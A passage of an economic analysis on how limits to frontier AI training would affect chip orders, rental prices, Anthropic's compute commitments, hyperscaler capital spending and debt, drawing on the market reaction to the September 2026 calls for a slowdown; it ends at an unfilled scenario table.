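Final training runs at the five leading developers take at most about 2.5 percent of the world's compute, and all their development takes at most about 25 percent. The row for 195 therefore shows what would happen if a rule stopped the final runs and nobody found another use for the chips, and the row for 150 shows the same for all development. Both are worst cases, because customers would use at least some of the freed capacity.

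How sharply orders fall depends on how fast the industry is growing. The percentage fall in purchases equals the percentage fall in wanted capacity multiplied by

capacity wanted ÷ purchases

When capacity doubles in a year, as in the table, the multiplier is 200 ÷ 120, or about 1.7. When it triples, as the world's stock of AI chips roughly did in 2025, the multiplier is 300 ÷ 220, or about 1.4. In a mature industry growing 20 percent a year, it would be 120 ÷ 40, or 3. If growth slowed that much, the same rule would cut orders by about twice as large a percentage.

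The effect on purchases also depends on whether a rule lowers demand once or permanently slows its growth. If desired capacity drops 10 percent below its old path and then doubles every year as before, purchases are 17 percent below their old path in the first year and 10 percent below it after that. If growth instead slows permanently from 100 to 50 percent a year, purchases are 42 percent lower in the first year and 56 percent lower in the second.

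Most chips still work when their owners replace them. Owners usually replace them because a newer chip does more with the same power and floor space, so they can postpone replacement when they expect weaker demand. If an owner with 100 units of capacity lowered its target from 200 to 180, it would need to buy 100 units if it retired 20, but only 90 if it retired 10. Buildings last much longer than chips. If only 4 percent of them needed replacing each year, the same 10 percent cut in the target would reduce construction by 19 percent, from 104 units to 84.

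### What a shortage absorbs

The table assumes that buyers can get everything they want. Suppose instead that they want a stock of 260 units, but factories can deliver only 120, which brings the stock to 200. A rule that reduced wanted capacity by up to 60 units, or 23 percent, would then shorten the queue without reducing purchases.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The supply figure is based on computing power, which is growing more slowly than memory bandwidth and so sets the long-run limit. The demand figure is based on two counts of tokens processed, one for Google and one for all providers together, and each had grown about tenfold in a year. Both counts mix large and small models, so some of the growth may come from small models that need little hardware. Prices also changed over the period.

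Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who made the supply estimate, also tried to estimate demand. About 47 percent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025. If all of them used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The estimated supply of 500 million to 20 billion would easily cover that for short questions, but possibly not for long coding sessions with 128,000 input tokens per request. The supply estimate is probably too low, since it counts only Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

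If both growth rates held, demand would rise 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. A full pause in development that moved every development chip to serving customers would expand the world's inference capacity by at most a third, from 75 units to 100. Demand would fill the added capacity in a little over three months. It would probably take longer in practice, because demand would grow more slowly without new models.

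Rental prices would fall before chip orders did. The owner of an installed chip gains by renting it out at any price above its running cost. Electricity for an H100 costs about 12 cents an hour, at 1,450 watts and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A buyer of a new chip also has to recover the purchase price, which at $30,000 over five years of constant use is about 68 cents an hour before interest, buildings and staff. If rents fell from $2 to 50 cents an hour, existing H100s would keep running, but nobody would have a reason to buy another for $30,000. Forecasters who tracked only how busy the chips were would miss this change.

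The newsletter FutureParty reported in April 2026 that the price of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips had nearly doubled and that OpenAI had dropped its video product Sora to free up capacity. If rental prices then halved, they would only return to roughly what customers had paid before the increase.

### Whether the shortage lasted into late 2026

Most of the evidence suggests that capacity was still short in October. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese technology press report on that month's earnings, describes customers queueing for cloud capacity and order books that run into 2028. Anthropic paid a large premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it probably would not have done if cheaper chips had been available. On 18 November, Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

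The shortage also showed signs of easing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, and lower prices and contract discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. In November, some servers were unsold and rents were falling. The shortage probably lasted through October, at least for recent chips, but by the end of November it was less clear how large a fall in demand the queue could still absorb.

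### Anthropic's purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future chips or computing capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Under such contracts, cloud companies keep getting paid after demand weakens. Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives the most detailed public example.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases from the amendment of 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud accounts for $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier. The next amendment, dated 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion and showed when the costs would be incurred, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

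| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Its commitments for the following twelve months are nearly 1.8 times that, so its payments would rise steeply even if it signed no more contracts. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend roughly $100 billion over those twelve months. Existing contracts therefore commit it to about 70 percent of that, and a rule that took effect in early 2027 could quickly reduce only the rest.

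Anthropic's third-quarter compute costs were more flexible, because about $5 billion, half of the total, went on short-term capacity. This capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It was a main reason for the company's $567 million operating loss, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

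If a rule reduced Anthropic's need for compute, the company would give up short-term capacity first. This would cut its spending by a larger percentage than its chip use. For example, if short-term capacity makes up half of the bill and costs twice as much per chip as long-term capacity, it accounts for only about a third of the chips. Anthropic will have less short-term capacity to give up as it carries out its plan to switch to cheaper long-term contracts and dedicated infrastructure of its own. The switch will save money if demand holds up, but Anthropic will lose more if demand falls.

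Anthropic also leaves a margin when it signs long-term contracts. EconoTimes reports that Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which growth should exceed about nine times in ten. If Anthropic has kept to this policy, its contracts cover less capacity than it expects to need, and it would still use the chips it has committed to if demand fell moderately. But those odds depend on the forecast being accurate, and past growth is little help in estimating the chance of a ban on sales or training.

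### Who bears the loss if a rule idles the capacity

Anthropic is the first to bear the risk that demand for its models falls. It owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its models are used, as Kahn reports, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. By June, customers had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, little more than 1 percent of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk to them.

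Anthropic could absorb a temporary loss because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice its commitments for the next twelve months. To cover several years of payments up to 2030, it would need much higher revenue or new investors. A legal ban might excuse it from some payments, depending on what each contract says about changes in the law.

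How the loss spreads beyond Anthropic depends on the contract. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* collects the terms of several deals from the other parties' filings.

| Deal | Terms | Who loses if Anthropic no longer needs the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029; either side can cancel on 90 days' notice | Anthropic pays about $3.75 billion during the notice period, then SpaceX needs another customer |
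| TeraWulf | 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028 | Anthropic, unless the lease lets it leave early; TeraWulf if Anthropic cannot pay |
| Leased Google chips | A separate company owns the chips and has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it under a Broadcom guarantee | Anthropic while it can pay; after that Broadcom and the lenders |

Anthropic would have avoided about $36 billion in later payments if it had given SpaceX notice at the end of September 2026. SpaceX would have kept the chips and the power contracts and tried to find another tenant. It might have found one quickly in a shortage, but after an industry-wide pause, most of the likely tenants would have been giving up capacity too.

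Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the company's roughly 300-page filing, including warnings about regulation, possible nationalisation and its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic warns in the filing that this dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, the company also warns that tighter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere grow faster, and that new rules could limit the deployment of its models.

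In these accounts, regulation mainly threatens sales and market access, while weak demand creates the risk of paying for unused capacity. A rule could cause both problems at once by cutting revenue while payments for compute continued. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a small example. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought investors should have expected government intervention. He guessed that the dispute would be over within 48 hours, but the suspension lasted about two more weeks.

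Fixed payments also make it costly for one company to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if its rivals did not, but expects its rivals to join any slowdown. If Anthropic alone paused for long, it would keep paying for capacity that was harder to fill because of its rivals' sales.

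### Capital spending and lead times

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts that at 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies raised their full-year forecasts between January and October.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
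|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the forecasts leave about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. Spending would then be nearly flat or up by a few percent, after jumping 22 percent in the third quarter. At least part of this slowdown comes from slow supply rather than weaker demand. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion since July because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. It will presumably spend the money when the capacity arrives.

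These totals also include assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so a 42 percent fall in AI chip purchases would reduce the companies' total capital spending by a smaller percentage.

Lead times delay the effect of a rule further. Installing a delivered chip takes perhaps three to six months, and building a campus takes much longer. By July 2026, TeraWulf had signed its lease with Anthropic for capacity that arrives in 2027 and 2028. Some cloud order books already extend into 2028, so much of the spending in 2027 will follow decisions that companies made before any new rule.

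The earlier example shows the effect of such a delay. Buyers want 200 units at the end of the first year and 400 at the end of the second. At the start of the first year, a rule lowers both amounts by 25 percent, to 150 and 300. If buyers can't cancel their first-year orders, they take all 120 units and end the year with 200, which is 50 more than they want.

| Case | Purchases in year 1 | Purchases in year 2 | Total |
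|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Rule, buyers can change orders at once | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Rule, first-year orders are fixed | 120 | 140 | 260 |

Fixed orders hardly change the two-year total, but they move nearly all of the reduction into the second year, when purchases are 42 percent below the level without a rule. Purchases still rise from 120 to 140 that year, so suppliers would report growth, though they had expected their sales to double. An analyst who saw no fall in deliveries during the first year could wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect, but new orders and cancellations would show the effect sooner.

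### Debt

Cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres with cash from their operations. By October 2026, 钛媒体 was reporting that companies had negative free cash flow for the first time in years, meaning that they invested more cash than their operations produced. They have to cover the difference from savings or raise money from outside.

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to more than double the bonds they issue for AI in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and about two fifths of the capital spending the four companies above plan, although the Bank probably counts more companies. The Bank expects the industry's financing needs to grow again in 2027.

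Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. The figure is not an estimate of losses, and most of the exposure would cause no trouble if revenue grew as planned.

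Borrowing can keep construction going for a while after demand weakens. A developer that has already raised the money and signed a tenant usually gains more by finishing a half-built data centre than by abandoning it, because an unfinished building earns no rent. But an expected rule can stop a project that still needs loans, even while every existing chip is in use, because lenders care about revenue over many years.

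Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lenders provide $8 billion based on its expected rent. If a proposed rule lowers the expected rent by 20 percent and lenders reduce the loan in proportion, they offer $6.4 billion. The owner then has to put in $3.6 billion instead of $2 billion, or 80 percent more. A company with Google's resources might go ahead anyway, but a smaller one that depends on loans might cancel. Specialist landlords are therefore likely to react to a rule sooner than the largest cloud companies do when building data centres for themselves.

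In the *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thinks the resulting links make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. In one circular link, Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips and also guarantees most of the debt of the company that bought some of them to lease to Anthropic. If a rule left Anthropic unable to pay, Broadcom could have to cover up to $29 billion of debt just as new orders for its chips were falling. Lenders might then charge other chip and data-centre companies more, including some whose customers the rule did not affect.

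## What the September 2026 calls for a slowdown did to chip shares and orders

No government has limited training at every large developer, so nobody has seen how chip orders would respond. The closest thing to a trial came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies said models should improve more slowly. Chip shares fell sharply on the next trading day. Rents for AI chips fell later in the autumn, but the evidence points mainly to other causes.

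### What the companies promised

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower improvement of frontier models so that safety work could catch up. He also proposed independent audits and cooperation on safety standards. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night.

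*Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had signalled any change to its capital plans or training budgets, and that Sam Altman posted early on Monday that pacing did not mean stopping. So investors had to guess what would slow down. *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, distinguishes slower model releases, slower growth in the size of training runs, and cuts in data-centre spending. Slower releases would only delay some sales, while spending cuts would reduce orders throughout the supply chain.

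A law also looked unlikely. On Monday President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, Associated Press). Share prices that day therefore reflect a call for a voluntary slowdown that the US government opposed. A binding rule for every developer would probably have moved them more.

### Closing prices on 14 September

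Nvidia closed 3.4 percent lower and lost $176.6 billion in market value, according to 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). The loss was two fifths of the value it had gained on 27 August, after it forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for its 2028 financial year, which covers most of 2027. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reported that the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung had already fallen in Seoul. The table combines these accounts with closing figures from Choe and 金融界.

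| Share or index | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 30 chip companies | −5.9 percent |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4 percent |
| Micron | Memory | −5.3 percent |
| SK Hynix (Seoul) | Memory | −6.3 percent |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory and other electronics | −4.1 percent |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7.3 percent |
| Coherent | Optical parts for networks | −12.7 percent |
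| Teradyne | Chip-testing machines | −13.3 percent |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7 percent |
| Kospi | South Korea's main share index | −3.3 percent |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.5 percent |

Nvidia fell less than most of its suppliers. Orders for chipmaking machines depend on growth in chip output, so they swing more than chip sales, just as chip orders swing more than demand for compute. Optical parts connect the servers in large clusters, so their makers are sensitive to both training and the pace of construction. The share price falls are consistent with investors fearing that the industry would build more slowly, but they can't show whether investors were worried about training in particular.

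Shares in the largest buyers of chips did better than shares in the sellers. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1.4 and 2 percent on Monday morning, while Amazon fell 1.6 percent. At the close, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta was up 2.8 percent and the technology sector was down 1.7 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Investors seem to have expected the cloud companies to keep their revenue and spend less on construction. If they had expected people to use less AI, they would have had reason to sell those companies' shares too.

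### Other reasons to sell that day

Investors also had worries unrelated to the call. Oil prices were rising because of fighting in the Middle East, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. The yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future and make borrowing for data centres more expensive.

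But most of the rise in yields had come earlier. The 10-year yield ended the day at 4.98 percent, up from 4.96 percent late on Friday. Software companies did well, although higher rates should hurt them too. Choe reports that Autodesk rose 7.8 percent and Adobe 5.3 percent. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 13 percent, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026). The call for a slowdown is therefore the most likely reason chip shares fell about 5.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500.

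On Tuesday the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell 0.84 percent, after falling 0.6 percent on Monday. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed Tuesday's fall to the expected rate rise. Comparing prices before the weekend with prices a few days later would therefore mix the effect of the calls for a slowdown with that of the expected rate rise.

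Doubts about AI spending had also been pushing down chip shares for months. The shares were already 14 percent below their June high before trading began in New York on Monday. The June and July figures in the next table come from two Reuters reports published by The Star, *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (2026) and *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

| Date | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | S&P 500 | Main worry |
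|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | −7.9 percent | −1.4 percent | AI spending funded by debt, higher interest rates |
| 7 July | −4.7 percent | −0.5 percent | Whether the AI rally could last, after Samsung's results |
| 14 September | −5.9 percent | −0.5 percent | The call for a slowdown |

A day like 14 September was therefore not unusual for chip shares in 2026. Nvidia had already lost about 5 percent in the four trading days before the call, though some of that loss may reflect the argument over safety, because the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

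Two of the other large falls, at SoftBank and Z.ai, also had other causes. Altman had said in an interview published on Saturday that OpenAI would probably delay its share sale until 2027, which would postpone a large payout for SoftBank. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese developer, fell 9 percent in Hong Kong the day after it announced plans to raise about $5 billion, partly by issuing new shares. Z.ai could gain customers if American developers slowed down, so its fall is poor evidence of what investors thought a slowdown would do.

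Even the 5.4-point gap does not measure an expected loss of orders. A share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage it would do:

fall in price ≈ rise in probability × loss of value if it happens

The gap implies that investors raised the probability of a real slowdown by about 14 percentage points if they thought one would cut the value of chip companies by 40 percent, or by about 36 points if they expected a loss of only 15 percent. Prices from a single day are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

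### What analysts expected to happen to spending

The investment research firm Bernstein thought the fall was excessive. According to 财新网, it argued that a slowdown is not a pause, that inference drives more of the demand for AI chips, and that chips were in short supply. Madison Rezaei, a Bernstein analyst quoted by Moadel, said many investors had nevertheless started to ask what would happen if training slowed.

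Bernstein's claim about inference is plausible for the world as a whole but less so for the leading developers, because OpenAI used about half of its compute for development in 2025 and Anthropic used about 60 percent. The shortage is the better argument, because a supplier with more customers than it can serve can lose some demand without losing sales. Both arguments apply mainly to the next year or so of orders, since a fixed limit on training makes extra chips less valuable as a fleet grows.

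Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, expected spending to move from research towards earning money from existing models. In 财联社's *“AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？* (2026), he says that the three chief executives' agreement would lengthen the development cycle but would not change spending on chips, power and infrastructure. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson also thought that data-centre owners could earn more from what they had, but he told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have."

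Leung and Luria disagree mainly about how much unmet demand there is for existing models. Leung is right if customers are waiting for capacity, because a cloud company can then sell more of the same service only by adding chips. If its present data centres can already handle the demand for existing models, Luria is right that it has little reason to build. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses and its cash flow rose because it kept using the ones it had.

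Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank was more concerned about share prices than about orders. She said technology companies' valuations rested on strong demand and the assumption that models would keep improving quickly, so investors might question those valuations even if sales held up. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said investors were asking whether the pursuit of safety would reduce capital spending or slow its growth.

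Others doubted that anyone would slow down. Gary Tan at the fund manager Allspring questioned whether the rest of the industry would accept the current ranking of companies and hold back. Technology analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to use a slowdown to catch up, and pointed out that China was not slowing. If they are right, a voluntary slowdown moves some orders from the leaders to their rivals. Luria did not think a slowdown had begun, because no lab had announced that it was halting training.

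### Why memory makers fell too

Moadel reported on Monday morning that memory makers were leading the fall, with a fund of memory shares down 7 percent, compared with 2 percent for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. They fell even though a shift from training to inference should help them, since inference needs a lot of memory.

By the close, Micron and SanDisk no longer stood out from other chip companies. Micron fell 5.3 percent and SanDisk 5 percent, while the chip index fell 5.9 percent. Both fell more than Nvidia, but this is common. On 24 August, without any call for a slowdown, Micron fell 5.8 percent, twice Nvidia's 2.9 percent, according to Trading Economics' *US Stock Market Mixed as Chipmakers Slide* (2026). On 14 September, Micron's loss was about 1.6 times Nvidia's. SanDisk had also lost 29 percent in a single week that summer, Newsday (2026) reported. These comparisons don't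 suggest that investors thought the call was especially bad for memory.

Memory makers' shares swing widely because their profits depend heavily on memory prices, which rise during shortages and fall when shortages ease. Suppose a company sells memory for $100 that costs $40 to make. If the price drops by 10 percent, its profit falls from $60 to $50, or by 17 percent. Slower growth in AI could therefore hurt profits by lowering prices, even if the company sold as much memory as before.

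Memory sales also depend on the number of chips sold. SK Hynix is the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's AI chips. If Nvidia sold 20 percent fewer chips, each chip would need 25 percent more memory to keep SK Hynix's sales unchanged. Investors who expected fewer data centres could sell memory shares even if they agreed with Bernstein about inference. Chanana thought projects already under way would protect memory makers and suppliers of networking, cooling and power equipment.

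### Sales and rents in the two months after the call

In November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About six of the quarter's thirteen weeks came after the call on 12 September. But customers had ordered most of the chips sold that quarter before the call, so the revenue is weak evidence of how it affected new orders.

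Nvidia's profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion. At that rate, the company would take about 19 years to earn its 14 September market value. Most of the share price therefore depends on sales far beyond the orders customers have already placed, so it can fall while the order book stays full.

The cloud companies' plans are a little more informative because the companies could revise them. In October, the 2026 spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were still well above their January forecasts. Chip industry sources had predicted this in Liu (2026), *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*. But only a few months of 2026 were left, so plans for 2027 would be a better test.

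Chip rents respond faster than sales or annual plans. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost 48 percent more in late November than in late August, even after a fall of nearly 9 percent since early November. If both figures come from the same index, rents had risen by about 62 percent between late August and their peak. Some of that rise may have come before the call, but rents were evidently still high eight weeks after it. If developers had cut back on computing in September, chips should have been easier to rent in October.

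### The rental surplus of November

By the end of November the shortage had eased. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November, described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents under multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a summary of the report in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

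| Chips | Change in rent | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some advanced Nvidia chips, multi-year contracts | Down 30–40 percent | A few weeks to late November |
| B200 and B300, three to five years, one customer | Down 20 percent | Compared with the October average |
| B300, index of rental deals | Down 24 percent | Since mid-October |
| H200, index of rental deals | Down 16 percent | Since its recent peak |
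| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | From $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour | Reported in late November |

SpaceX's new price for small clusters is about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid, so the cut mainly removed a premium charged to smaller customers. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. He is selling those clusters, so his word is weak evidence. If he is right, the surplus began in small clusters and the September call was not its main cause, because less training should have lowered rents for large training clusters first.

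The reports give several causes. The US rule of 19 November on remote access will probably redirect some chips from Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia to American customers. Borrowing had also become more expensive, and delays in data-centre construction had reduced demand for chips. A company without a powered building for its chips has good reason to postpone an order, so chips can be in surplus while data-centre space is short.

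Some customers had rented more servers than they needed. Brokers told The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they no longer wanted. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, equal to roughly 4 percent of its computing capacity at the end of 2025. It had far larger deliveries of newer chips on the way, so the decision fits a move to better hardware at least as well as a fall in its need for compute.

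The remote-access rule cannot explain the whole decline, because B300 rents had been falling for a month before the government issued it. An expected increase in supply probably contributed. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Multi-year rents also seem to have fallen further than short-term ones, as they would if customers expected chips to become more plentiful. That comparison is rough, because the rents are for different chips from different sellers.

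None of these accounts names the September call as a cause. The call could have contributed indirectly by making lenders more cautious about AI, but interest rates were rising anyway. Anthropic's pretraining delay could have added some spare capacity in November, but the delay came too late to have started the fall in B300 rents.

Investors reacted more strongly to the falling rents than they had to the call. On 24 November, when SemiAnalysis reported signs of a broader cooldown in rental prices, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6 percent. CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI chips, each lost 11 percent. Part of Nvidia's loss reversed a rise after Jensen Huang was reinstated at the company.

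Lower rents had not yet made new chips unprofitable. SpaceX was offering Anthropic's H200s to new customers for about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. A chip rented out all year at that rate would bring in about $43,800. Even if the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the rent would cover that in 11 months, not counting power, buildings and staff.

Multi-year rents matter more for companies that borrow to buy chips. If the expected rent of the $10 billion data centre in the earlier example fell by 35 percent and lenders cut their loan by the same percentage, the owner would have to put in $4.8 billion instead of $2 billion. Some smaller cloud companies could not raise that much and would have to cancel or postpone their chip orders, even though each chip would still earn more than it cost.

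## Forecasting chip and data-centre demand under different rules

Rents fell in November 2026 for several reasons, none of them a limit on training. To forecast the effect of such a limit, an analyst first needs to know what buyers would have ordered without it. Banks, research groups and the International Energy Agency (IEA) publish projections that can serve as this baseline, but the gaps between them are larger than the effect most rules would have.

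### What published projections assume about policy

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that they will use roughly 1,000 a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, one of three main scenarios that Evans (2026) describes in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief. This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The Current Policies Scenario includes only those already in law or in force, and the third scenario works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050.

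The three scenarios differ in energy and climate policy, and none is defined by a limit on AI development. The IEA does consider other ways growth could slow. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), it warns that data-centre growth depends on market sentiment and that shortages of chips and power equipment make very fast growth less likely. The demand chapter of its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* covers financial markets and physical bottlenecks, and discusses public policy as a source of support.

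Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70 percent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. At that rate, it would reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In a related analysis, Epoch AI calls its trend lines simple extrapolations, not forecasts that take everything into account. Because these projections extend past spending, a new rule would change them only after it had changed the spending data.

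*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum 2026), a study for Goldman Sachs, starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales and works out the buildings and power those chips would need. It puts total spending at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. The study then varies four assumptions: how long chips stay useful, what data centres cost, which kinds of chips companies buy, and how long bottlenecks delay construction. None of these covers limits on AI development. Chip life matters most, because owners who replace chips every six years instead of every four buy far fewer of them.

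Lee and Greenbaum also argue that the mix of training and inference hardly changes total investment, and that a faster move to inference brings revenue forward but leaves the amount of infrastructure about the same. This is reasonable when developers change the mix by choice, but less so when a rule forces the change, because a developer that has to stop training may not find an equally valuable use for the chips.

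One forecast, from Jefferies, estimates how much revenue Nvidia would lose to the November restriction on remote access. But that rule restricts who may use the chips and does not limit AI development.

Projections differ widely even under present policy. According to 界面新闻's Chinese news report *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), the IEA expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centres by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, with three quarters of the new investment going to AI. Lee and Greenbaum's total for 2026 to 2030 is about $6 trillion. Analysts' consensus for the largest cloud companies alone, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, adds up to $5.4 trillion over the same years. These figures cover different things. Lee and Greenbaum include power plants, for instance, and the cloud companies' totals include assets unrelated to AI. Anyone estimating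 spending under a new rule therefore has to choose which projection to use as the baseline.

### A scenario model

A small model can combine the effects discussed so far. As in the earlier example, buyers start with 100 units of computing capacity, 20 percent wears out each year, and the capacity they want doubles every year. Without a new rule, they buy 120 units in the first year and 240 in the second.

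The assumed doubling falls between recent growth and the growth implied by spending forecasts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The consensus in Vanguard's figures is that spending will rise 42 percent in 2027, which implies 1.8-fold growth in computing power if chips keep becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

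The first three inputs determine how much capacity a rule leaves without a use:

unused capacity = share covered × cut within that share × (1 − part replaced)

Freed compute counts as "replaced" here only if its new use doesn't reduce chip orders. If a developer moves freed chips to customers who would otherwise have had to wait, total use and orders stay the same, so the compute is replaced. If the developer would otherwise have bought new chips for those customers, orders fall and the compute does not count as replaced, even though every chip is busy.

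The fourth input is the change in customer demand, measured as a percentage of all the capacity buyers would have wanted. A rule can reduce demand by slowing the arrival of better models. The model doubles this change in the second year, on the assumption that customers then miss two years of improvement instead of one. So, for the first year,

capacity wanted = 200 × (1 − unused capacity + change in demand)

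purchases = capacity wanted − 80

The fifth input is how many months of orders buyers can no longer change. If it is nine months, buyers must take at least 90 of the 120 units.

Every number in the next table is an assumption. Each cell gives a mild, a central and a severe value.

| Assumed input | Present rules | Waiting period | Cap on development | Multi-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
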